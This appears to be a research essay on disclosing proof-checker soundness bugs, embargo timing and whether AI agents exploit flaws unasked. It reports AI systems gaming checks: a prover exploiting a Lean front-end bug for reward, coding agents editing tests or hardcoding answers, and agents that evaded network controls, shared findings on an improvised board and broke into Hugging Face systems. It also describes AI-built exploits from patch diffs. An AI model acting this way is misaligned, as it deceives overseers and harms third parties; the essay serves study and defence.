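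Both tests told the models which files to read. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 920 flaws in 139 projects, instead has agents search a whole project, typically more than 600,000 lines long. The agents were good at writing patches but struggled to find and trigger the flaws. An attacker who has a report with a working example can therefore skip the part of the job that is hardest for models. But a proof kernel is much smaller than these projects, so a model has less code to search.

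By November, models were finding many flaws without being given a description of them. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) records 334 reports from seven models that searched compiled parts of Windows. Reviewers rejected 58 of the reports. OpenAI's Sol found 116 different bugs and Anthropic's Opus found 56. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, found between 13 and 19 each. One of them, DeepSeek's, cost about $11 per bug.

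These models could report any bug, but an embargo hides one particular bug. An attacker who finds another flaw doesn't need the secret report. *ExploitGym* (2026) asks agents to turn a described flaw into an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 captured the target's secret in 36 tasks but used the described flaw in only 15 of them. It may have remembered some of the other flaws from old versions of the software. Keeping one report private therefore does little for a program with hundreds of undiscovered flaws, though it can do more for a small kernel with only a few.

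Once a fix is out, a one-sentence description of the flaw can be enough for an AI agent to work out an attack. Apple described one macOS flaw as an out-of-bounds write that it had addressed with "improved bounds checking". In *An Apple Kernel Bug, Brought to You by Microsoft*, Maine and Dang (2026) gave Claude a link to Apple's security notes, a repaired system, and an unrepaired one to attack. Claude compared the text inside the two versions and found a new error message about an excessive length, next to the added check. It then built a fake file server that crashed the unrepaired system. The whole job took a few hours. Claude wrongly concluded that the attack needed an unusual setting, but the attack still worked after the researchers deleted that setting. Lean's source code and release notes are public, so a fix to its kernel gives an agent better clues than Apple's did.

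### Proof kernels in March and July

The most direct test on proof checkers was in March 2026, when the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The comparison is not quite fair to Rocq, because the model had better expert tips for Rocq than for Lean.

An embargo on the flaws behind those seven proofs would have protected little, since anyone with the same model and similar tips could have found them. The case for secrecy is stronger with Lean, where the model failed even though the Collatz bug was already in the kernel. A description of how the kernel handled phantom parameters would probably have helped the model a great deal.

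That advantage lasted about four months. In July Hulin found another Lean kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kumar's AI-assisted work exploited the Collatz bug before anyone had reported it, whatever explains the coincidence with the nanoda report. By September, Trail of Bits had also found its string-slicing fault with GPT-5.6. We can't tell from these finds how long a search takes on average, because nobody knows how many other people searched the kernel and found nothing.

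If the tips explain much of the difference between seven and none, a maintainer who keeps an exploit private but names the faulty component may already be revealing most of what an attacker needs. Someone could test this by repeating the experiment with no tips for either program and then with equally detailed tips for both. Including newer models would show how quickly the need for tips is disappearing.

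### How often people report the same flaw

Counting how often people independently find the same flaw is another way to estimate the value of secrecy. Maintainers argued about this on the oss-security mailing list in April and May 2026. Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat anything found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop handling it under embargo. Clemens Lang, who works on encryption at Red Hat, replied that several groups using language models had reported the same issue while it was still under embargo. Greg KH saw duplicate reports for the Linux kernel within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

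Douglas Bagnall estimated that perhaps a third of valid security bugs at Samba, which makes file-sharing software, were being reported more than once. The invalid reports all differed, so a second report of the same bug suggested that it was real. Bagnall still saw a reason to keep coordinating fixes. Language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time.

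A poster called ROI AI objected that there was little evidence of duplicates, having sent about a dozen reports to one major project without any yet being called a duplicate. Jacob Bachmeyer answered that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without replying, so the lack of a reply doesn't show that a report was new. He also suggested dropping the embargo when a duplicate arrives, because it shows that the flaw is easy to find. In a later message, he said projects should refuse embargoes for these flaws altogether. An embargo slows the repair, and a maintainer can't know who else has run the same tool and kept quiet about the result.

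Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models suggests a lower rate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only two findings marked as duplicates among 2,736 entries, but 18 of the flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger marked 202 findings as fixed, so if the 18 are among them, about 9% of the fixed flaws were patched before Anthropic's report. The ledger covers hundreds of projects, many of which attract far less attention than Linux or Samba, and maintainers had not yet dealt with most of the reports.

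Estimates from before AI agents were also well below the one-third figure for Samba. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a private stock of flaws within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws and put the figure at 15–20%.

Flaws differ more than an average shows. Some are close to public already, while others remain hidden from every model tested. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months, and had models search old copies of the code for them. When nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna had all missed a bug, another model found it only 5% of the time. When all nine runs had found a bug, another model also found it 87% of the time. If the models had picked bugs at random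 within each type, the figure would have been between 12% and 17%.

The same study somewhat supports the Linux kernel rule that treats only bugs found by AI as public. The best run found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. People more often found bugs that appear only in a particular environment or when somebody looks at the output, while the models were better at spotting wrong comparisons or arithmetic. A flaw that a mathematician notices because Lean does something odd in a real project may stay private longer than one that a model finds by reviewing code.

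Someone who finds a flaw can use this to decide how to report it, by running a few public models over the relevant code several times, without a hint, and counting how often they find the flaw. One run of Luna over all 20 projects cost about $15, which even a volunteer could afford. A single run that misses the flaw is weak evidence, since Paina and colleagues found that two runs of the same model shared only about 60% of their findings. If nine runs all miss it, the case for an embargo is stronger. However, the bugs in this study were ordinary ones in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and nobody has checked whether the same percentages apply to proof kernels.

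Duplicate reports don't measure what attackers know, because attackers don't file reports. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. The study compares 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview, which was not public, with Chinese and Russian firms that could not use it. Relative to the Chinese and Russian firms, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The number that attackers exploited did not change, so the share exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

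The share of disclosed flaws that attackers use can fall even if the number of attacks doesn't. If a firm discloses 100 flaws, one of which attackers use, and then finds and discloses another 100 that attackers have missed, the share drops from 1% to 0.5%. But the fall does suggest that attackers weren't already using most of the extra flaws. They also lacked the model that found them. The OpenAI models that Selsam used on Lean gave defenders a similar lead, which lasts until attackers can get an equally strong model.

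### The economics of disclosure timing

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes was a good idea. He compared a flaw that a well-meaning researcher finds and publishes with one that attackers find first and use quietly. Publication leads to attacks on everyone who hasn't updated, so it is worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves. If a program has so many flaws that repairing one hardly affects an attacker's chances, the benefit is small.

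Rescorla's argument depends on the rate of rediscovery, which was low in 2004. A higher rate strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws rather than keeping them secret.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu added the software company's incentives in a 2008 paper. In their model, a coordinator chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and the company chooses when to release a patch. The company pays for the patch but bears only part of its users' losses, so it tends to wait too long. The threat of publication makes it act sooner. The best deadline is usually between immediate publication, which exposes users before a patch exists, and permanent secrecy, which removes the pressure to write one. This is the reasoning behind limits such as 90 days.

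*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on releasing AI models, argues that AI undermines this reasoning. Coordinated disclosure gives defenders an advantage because they know about a flaw and attackers don't. That advantage disappears when attackers can easily find the flaw themselves. The paper proposes giving defenders the stronger model first, as Anthropic did for the firms that Mosk studied.

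Lean's developers hardly need a deadline, since they already fix many kernel bugs within hours. A firm publication date would do more good with benchmark owners, who are much more like the company in the 2008 model. Correcting a grader costs the owner money and may embarrass it, while most of the harm from a wrong score falls on people who use that score to choose models.

### A calculation with illustrative rates

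Suppose hostile parties find a flaw at a constant average rate r. The chance that at least one of them has found it within time t is

1 − e^(−rt)

This example assumes that attackers discover a flaw at an average rate of once a week while it is private and once every ten minutes after it becomes public. Both rates are illustrative, though the public one matches the ten minutes between Madhavapeddy's fix and the first suspicious requests to his website. If the repair takes an hour, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before it is fixed is 0.6% if the flaw is private and 99.8% if it is public. If the repair takes 30 days, the chance is 98.6% even if the flaw stays private.

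The conclusion depends heavily on the private rate, so the table adds two slower rates. The first assumes that outsiders find a third of flaws within 30 days. That fraction comes from Samba, but Bagnall didn't give a period for it. The second uses the top of the 2017 range, a fifth within a year.

| Average wait before a hostile party finds the flaw | Found within 1 hour | Within 7 days | Within 30 days |
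|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (public) | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 week (private) | 0.6% | 63% | 98.6% |
| 74 days (private, a third found in 30 days) | 0.06% | 9% | 33% |
| 4.5 years (private, a fifth found in a year) | Under 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

At the 2017 rate, a month of secrecy carried little risk. At one discovery a week, a month of secrecy is almost useless, and a seven-day embargo usually fails. An hour of secrecy works at all three private discovery rates.

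The same formula can test Bachmeyer's argument that embargoes slow down repairs. A private repair has the better chance of finishing before an attacker finds the flaw as long as

private repair time ÷ public repair time < public discovery rate ÷ private discovery rate

With the illustrative rates, the right-hand side is about 1,000, so a repair that takes an hour in public could take up to 42 days in private before secrecy made matters worse. If an attacker needs three hours to use a public report, as a case like Apple's might suggest, and finds the private flaw in a day on average, the right-hand side is only 8. A private repair that took nine hours would then be worse than a public one that took one. Bachmeyer is right about flaws that models find very easily, but he is right about other flaws only if the private process is extremely slow.

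The real discovery rate depends on how many people are looking. Twenty hostile searchers who each have a 5% chance of success in a week would together make about one discovery a week. After July many more people examined Lean's kernel, so the rate probably rose even for flaws that were no easier to find. But most of those people wanted to report what they found, so a count of duplicate reports would overstate the danger from attackers.

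Maintainers also can't freely choose how long repairs take. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation that receives reports faster than it can deal with them. In the model, its backlog grows, it sorts reports less well, and every flaw waits longer. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 629. Outside firms had confirmed roughly 4,000 more that Anthropic had not yet passed on. Maintainers aren't repairing flaws they haven't heard of, so secrecy at that stage gives other people time to find the flaws without helping defenders.

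### Who remains exposed after the release

Many users will still be running the old version when a fix comes out. If users update at a constant rate, with an average delay of 30 days, the share still exposed after t days is e^(−t/30), or 79% after a week and 5% after 90 days. If a fifth of users never update and the rest follow the same pattern, 83% remain exposed after a week and 24% after 90 days.

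Real delays probably vary more than a constant rate implies. A study that Mosk cites found that flaws already under attack stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days but an average of 34. At a constant rate, an average of 34 would give a median of about 24. Those figures cover how long companies took to write patches, but the time users take to install them very likely also includes many quick cases and a few extremely slow ones. For proof checkers, the slow cases are the pinned versions in benchmarks and training runs.

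Suppose a repair takes seven days whether or not the flaw is public. If the flaw is published immediately, users are exposed for almost all of the seven days before the release. With an embargo and a rate of one hostile discovery a week, they are exposed for an average of 2.6 days. Secrecy prevents about 4.4 days of exposure, and perfect secrecy would prevent seven. After the release, the average user who eventually updates is exposed for another 30 days. Reducing that delay to 20 days would prevent more exposure than a perfect seven-day embargo.

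This comparison treats all users alike, but a bounty site that accepts proofs from strangers is at far greater risk from a day of exposure than a mathematician who checks only her own work. If the seven-day embargo lets the site's owner install the fix on release day, it may matter more than everyone else taking a month to install it.

Researchers could replace all of these rates with measurements:

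- For the private rate, they could give public models an old Lean kernel containing a flaw that came to light after the models' training data ended, without internet access or hints, and record how long each search takes. The many failed searches should count too.
- For the public rate, they could repeat the runs with the original bug report, then with only the release note. The difference would show how much each document adds.
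- Maintainers could publish the date of every independent report of the same flaw. That would give a rate of rediscovery by friendly parties.
- Lean projects record the version they use in a small text file, so a scan of public repositories would show how quickly they update after a soundness fix. Benchmark owners and AI companies would have to provide their own figures.

Maintainers would still have to guess the number of hostile searchers, but they could inform that guess by rechecking proofs submitted before a flaw became public and counting how many exploited it.

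### Which delays are worth their cost

Posting a working exploit is hardest to justify when the flaw takes an hour to repair. Keeping the flaw secret for that hour does users almost no harm and, at any plausible rate of private rediscovery, almost always keeps the exploit from attackers until the fix is out. Open reporting looks better when the repair will take a month and public models keep finding the flaw. By the end of that month, secrecy has probably failed, and users have lost time in which they could have changed checkers or stopped accepting proofs from strangers.

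An embargo of a few days is defensible. Giving the developers of other checkers two or three days to prepare repairs carries a 25–35% risk of hostile discovery if discoveries occur at a rate of one a week, but only 3–4% if a third of flaws come to light in 30 days. The length of the embargo should depend on how much repair work remains. Once every affected project has a tested repair, waiting longer adds risk and no benefit, even if the agreed embargo has not expired.

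Separate checkers also make secrecy last longer. If a false proof has to exploit a different flaw in each of two checkers, and attackers find each flaw independently once a week on average, the chance that they find both within seven days is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%, instead of 63% for a single flaw. After 30 days, the chance of finding both is still 97%. At the slower Samba-based rate, the chance after 30 days falls from 33% for one flaw to 11% for both. A flaw that the checkers share gives no extra time.

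Publishing a flaw need not change how often a model in a sealed test or training run exploits it, because the operator decides what the model can read.

Secrecy also has a cost for people who rely on false results in the meantime. Let H be the harm if an attacker exploits the flaw before the repair, and c the harm from each day that users go without a warning. A seven-day embargo is worthwhile if

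H × (chance of discovery in public − chance in private) > 7c

At one hostile discovery a week, the chances differ by 37 percentage points, so the embargo is worthwhile only if a day without a warning does less than about 5% as much harm as an exploit. At the Samba-based rate, the limit is 13%. When nobody has yet misused the flaw, a day without a warning does almost no harm, and a short embargo is easily justified. If a false proof is already attracting attention, or a company is about to choose a model based on a suspect score, the harm may be large enough to rule out even a day of complete silence.

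Maintainers can reduce the harm secrecy does to users by publishing a warning without the exploit, though the warning also helps attackers find the flaw by narrowing their search. Publishing the warning is still the better choice once people are relying on a false theorem, because an attacker may never exploit the flaw, while the harm from the existing theorem grows each time somebody builds on it.

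## Whether agents exploit known flaws without being asked

Estimates of how quickly attackers find a flaw assume that someone is looking for one. If agents exploit published flaws only when people direct them to, maintainers need to keep the report from hostile people until a fix is out. If agents also exploit flaws on their own to pass a check, an honest user's agent can do the same damage. For example, a mathematician might ask for a proof and receive one that passes only because it exploits a bug in the checker. Maintainers would then also have to keep the report from all agents, including those working for honest users.

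### The DeepSeek prover

Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which a person made an agent look sneaky. Kumar's false Collatz disproof was also a deliberate demonstration. Breitner works on Lean's kernel, so he would probably hear about a public case. He would be unlikely to see what happens inside a company's training run, which is where the best-documented case occurred.

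DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in a large version and a much smaller one. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 proofs of each theorem, and Lean's check of each proof determined its reward. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports "an unexpected finding" about the small version. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition, it solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs directly, including 13 that the large version could not solve. It solved only 11 when it reasoned first. The paper notes that the small version often used certain lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and describes this as a skill the model had discovered.

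They printed two of the proofs. One is about an n-by-n table of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, which limits how similar any two rows can be. The theorem states that if a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab is at most n. The proof rewrites ab and n as sizes of sets, then covers the step from one to the other, which is the entire theorem, with the single command "apply?". The proof never mentions orthogonality, yet the claim is false without it, since a table filled with 1s would give ab = n².

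People writing proofs use "apply?" to search Lean's library for theorems that might help. *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a proof-search tool, explains that leaving "apply?" in a finished proof has the same effect as leaving in "sorry", so both printed proofs are incomplete. It suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit the command while the large one had not. The tool bans "apply?" by default.

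Lean should have warned that these proofs were incomplete. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Lean had inserted a "sorry" automatically, but a mismatch between universe levels (the ranks into which Lean sorts its types) suppressed the usual warning. The fault was in Lean's front end, and the kernel had not certified a false theorem. An external checker, or a list of the axioms behind each theorem, would have revealed the "sorry". But the reward depended on the front end's report, so in the training run the flaw was as useful for getting reward as a kernel bug would have been.

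The training method could have spread the trick quickly. If only one proof in a group of 32 passes, its advantage is about +5.6 and each of the others gets about −0.2. Training therefore strongly reinforces a false proof that passes when the model can't otherwise prove the theorem. The developers also added accepted proofs to the examples for later rounds of training. Their results don't show at which stage the model began using the trick.

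Lean's developers have since repaired the front end, but the model still tries to exploit the flaw. In August 2026 *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* ran the small model on PutnamBench with Lean 4.15.0, a pinned version in which the exploit still works. When the model wrote complete proofs, the audit rejected almost a third of its successes as false at the smaller search budget and almost half at the larger. When a search procedure used Lean's verdicts to decide which proof plans to pursue, the audit rejected 11 of 27 successes at the smaller budget and 19 of 44 at the larger. The researchers don't attribute the difference to the search procedure, though they think it could bring out more exploits in a model that already produces them. Two provers from other developers produced no such proofs. On one set of 200 physics problems, the DeepSeek model tried something similar on only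 one and failed.

The audit also shows a benefit of publishing such flaws. The researchers, who write that they are not Lean experts, credit DeepSeek's own report with linking the suspicious pattern to a bug in Lean 4.9.0. They used that description to pick out doubtful proofs.

Nobody told the DeepSeek model to cheat, so Breitner's observation doesn't extend to models in training. But the case is weak evidence about the danger of bug reports. If Rute is right that the model found the trick by trial and error, keeping a report private would have made no difference. It's also unclear whether the model distinguished "apply?" from any other command that worked, and it wrote these proofs without any written reasoning to inspect.

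### A wager on a false proof

The two bettors who put $256 on the future of Lean proofs in September 2026 agree that some models will cheat. They disagree about how long a false proof could survive. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year of their announcement:

- Somebody posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it on Lean's public forum.
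- At least 48 hours pass before people discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a subtle misstatement of the theorem or an exploit of a bug in Lean, interpreted broadly.

Otherwise Thomas wins, and the loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

Max argues that companies have a financial incentive to use theorem proving because it is the best source of tasks that a computer can grade, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He expects models to become capable enough for their cheating to get past a quick expert review. He has also worked in computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips, and he doubts anyone can find every bug in advance.

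Thomas, who writes programs that manipulate Lean itself, expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. But he thinks that an exploit has to do something unusual, and that Lean offers only a limited number of places to do it. Reviewers can also examine an exported proof with as many tools as they like, without running any of its author's code. He worries about volume, because a small exploit is easy to find in a short file, but a model can now produce 100 million lines.

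Kumar's file would probably not have won Max the bet. Diagnosing the kernel bug took three days, but Max says that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

The result of the bet between Max and Thomas won't settle whether agents cheat without being asked. The terms require an AI-generated proof, but a person could have told the AI to cheat, and a misstated theorem would count even if every checker worked perfectly. The bettors say that a win for Max would be a sign of serious misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Readers could draw that conclusion only if someone also published the instructions the model had received. A win for Thomas would be equally hard to interpret, because companies rarely publish the false proofs they find in training.

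### Agents that can edit their own tests

The evidence of unasked cheating is much better for programming tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave coding agents 154 hard problems and made cheating easy. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, a blank solution, most of the tests and the script that ran them. It could read and change every file but had no web search. The researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem without telling the agent. They also watched for edits to the test files, had language models judge the submitted code, and reviewed suspicious cases by hand.

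Nine of the problems had faulty tests. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. For one input, every pair whose second number was 1 was correct, but the grader accepted only 20250126 and 1. An agent was very unlikely to pass that test without copying the expected answer from the file or changing the test.

The researchers tried three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. On the 145 sound problems, they clearly cheated in 5 of 435 runs, or about 1%. On the faulty problems, they wrote expected answers into their code in 9 of 27 runs, or a third. Claude Code also submitted many partial solutions to the sound problems, such as programs that printed 0 for every large input. The researchers counted these separately.

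These models are from 2025, and 27 runs is a small sample, but newer models behave similarly. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) ran eight 2026 models on the same nine faulty problems and found reward hacking in 23.6% of runs. This overstates the rate for models in general, because she had left out six others that cheated less than 8% of the time. She also cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of deliberately impossible tasks, on which leading models cheated up to 76% of the time.

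A wrongly rejected answer can therefore do harm beyond its effect on the score, because it gives an agent a reason to cheat. Benchmark owners should treat reports of false rejections as urgent. They can safely publish most of these reports, because knowing that a test rejects good answers isn't enough to let an agent pass it.

Asking an agent to prove a false statement is the proof-checking equivalent of the impossible task, because only an exploit can get the checker to accept a proof. The same is nearly true of a conjecture far beyond the agent's ability. An agent asked for a routine lemma has much less reason to look through Lean's bug reports.

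### The Hugging Face incident

According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing several models in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a benchmark where agents attack software to retrieve a secret string. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Its agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, shared discoveries through a message board they had improvised, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the evaluation, and no person had directed them to do this.

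Hard tasks were again prominent. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Such tasks made up only 22% of the benchmark (198 of 898).

Public information about the grader also affected what the agents did. Some read the ExploitGym paper and the grader's code on GitHub, and learned that the published grader checked both whether the agent had the right string and whether it had obtained the string through the intended flaw. Most agents already had the string by cheating but thought it would not be enough, so in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how the agent obtained the string, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

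This is the clearest published case of agents looking up a grader's rules unasked and acting on them. The case involves the grader's ordinary code, not a bug report, but an agent that searches for one could easily find the other. OpenAI had set up most of these agents to work separately, yet one agent's discovery soon reached others through the message board, and after engineers wiped the board, agents built a new one within days. An operator therefore can't assume that keeping a report from one agent also keeps it from the rest.

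A contributor to an online forum conjectured that the agents used the public grader code to practise fooling the language model they expected to judge them. The evidence is indirect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a related OpenAI model to review the agents' transcripts, and that model often accepted the agents' own view of what they had done. The contributor thinks the agents had learned to write transcripts that would have this effect. They predicted that the records would show the agents rehearsing the judge's role, but cited no record that did. A long transcript full of excuses could also mislead a reviewing model without having been written to do so.

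The incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents would behave this way, because the task was to attack software and the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part. But OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had rewarded them, so the test conditions do not fully explain the behaviour.

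None of these cases involves an agent that read about a flaw in a proof checker and exploited it without being asked. Cursor's audit comes close for graders, since its agents retrieved published fixes without being told to, but those fixes were answers to the tasks, not flaws in the grader. Zeng and colleagues measured how much published exploits help a model, but they had told their models to cheat.

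Researchers could test this by giving agents an old version of Lean and asking them to prove theorems, without mentioning bugs. Half of the agents would have access to a page describing a flaw in that version. Both groups would get some provable theorems and some false ones. If agents used the flaw only for false theorems, the main precaution would be to let them give up. If they also used it to save effort on provable ones, operators would have much more reason to block access to the page.

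### What models learn from texts about cheating

A public bug report may also end up in training data, along with the articles and arguments it prompts. Two sets of experiments at Anthropic in 2025 tested how training on such texts affects a model.

In the first, Nathan Hu and colleagues wrote two sets of fictional documents, one describing a Claude that often cheated for reward and the other a Claude that never did. Neither set included worked examples. A model trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for its code. Ordinary further training removed the worst of this behaviour, but the model remained slightly more inclined to seek reward than one that had not been trained on those documents.

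The second, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, is closer to the situation of an agent reading a bug report. They trained a model on documents that explained ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early so that it appeared to succeed. They then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to use them and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

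Mia Taylor and colleagues found a similar spread in 2025, which Gomez cites as evidence that hacking carries over to unrelated settings. One remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may cheat. The model still cheats, but it no longer learns to treat cheating as breaking the rules. Roger Dearnaley's *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* puts the reduction in wider misbehaviour at roughly 75–90%.

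A typical Lean bug report describes a fault in a program, not how AI models behave, so it resembles the documents in the second experiment more than those in the first. Training a model on the report probably does little harm by itself. It becomes dangerous if the company then uses a checker that still has the fault to reward the model. Replacing the checker removes that danger even if the report remains in the training data. News stories and forum posts about models that cheat are more like the fictional documents about Claude, and hiding bug reports would not keep them out of the training data.

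### Agents that report flaws

An agent that can recognise a faulty test could report it instead of exploiting it. Gomez tested whether agents would do this if they had a way to report. She added a reporting tool in some runs, a written policy prohibiting editing tests or copying in expected answers in others, and both in the rest of this group. In a separate condition, she added only a brief instruction against cheating to the prompt. Each condition had 360 runs.

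| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with a report through the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% | No tool |
| Brief instruction | 16.9% | No tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | No tool |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating. The other two, both Gemini models, still cheated, and one of them cheated more with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. The agents still solved about half of the problems, so they were not using reports as an excuse to give up.

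The reports were also accurate. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault, and the agent also cheated in only two of those runs. Without the tool, agents seldom passed on what they knew. Across all conditions, agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but mentioned one in their submitted answers in only 11.8%. Where the tool was available, monitoring the agents' reasoning and comments identified the fault in 38.2% of runs, and adding their reports raised this to 48.3%.

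The instructions told agents with the tool that a report was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of being told to prefer it. Gomez also counted any change to a test file as cheating, even when the agent's solution was correct. This was the case in 70 runs, more than a third of those she counted as cheating in the four main conditions. The results also come from just nine problems in one benchmark. They are good evidence that a reporting tool is worth trying, but a weak basis for predicting how much it would reduce cheating on Lean proofs.

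Companies could go further and reward models during training for reporting flaws. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was expanding graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Dearnaley proposes scoring a valid report higher than a correct answer, perhaps at 110%. The model would have to explain the flaw and submit two nearly identical answers that should both fail, where only the one with the exploit passes. Several judge models would examine the report, and a human security expert would confirm it. The company would then fix or withdraw the task.

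Nobody has tested this plan, and a model might learn to report every difficult task as broken. Dearnaley would catch some false reports by including tasks the company is confident are secure. A harder problem came up in an August 2026 forum discussion of a similar proposal. Training involves too many simultaneous attempts for human reviewers to keep up, but if a model judges the reports, training will reward whatever fools that model. One participant suggested giving the reported instructions to a weaker model and measuring whether its score rises.

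Proof kernels largely avoid this problem, since anyone can test a reported proof of False. The size of the reward is harder to get right. If a soundness bug brings a larger reward than a theorem, a model may attack the kernel instead of doing mathematics, and it will become better at finding exploits whether or not it always reports them. A company that wants models to search for soundness bugs should train them to do so in a separate run with a disposable copy of the checker, and give only a small reward for flaws that a model happens to find while proving theorems.

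### Where an agent's report should go

An agent should send its report to the organisation running it, through a channel that other agents can't read. Otherwise, other agents could learn a working exploit from the report. The agent shouldn't post the report on a public tracker, because an agent in a sealed test or training run shouldn't access the internet. Also, within minutes, thousands of copies of the same model could add to the duplicate reports that maintainers already have.

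The organisation should then run the exploit on both its pinned version of the checker and the current version. If only the pinned version accepts the exploit, the flaw is probably old, and the organisation should update. If the current version accepts it too, a person should send it privately to the maintainers within about a day, as with any other flaw that a laboratory finds. A fault in someone else's benchmark should go to that benchmark's owner. An agent on a mathematician's own computer should tell the user plainly that it has found a flaw and has not proved the theorem.

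Someone also has to check who wrote a bug report and whether it is true. Gomez's agents worked alone and had nothing to gain from a false report. She cites experiments by Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. On a proof marketplace, an agent might claim that a rival's valid proof exploits a bug. The marketplace could ask for a proof of False that uses the same bug, and leave the rival's proof in place until it either receives that proof of False or a different checker rejects the rival's proof.
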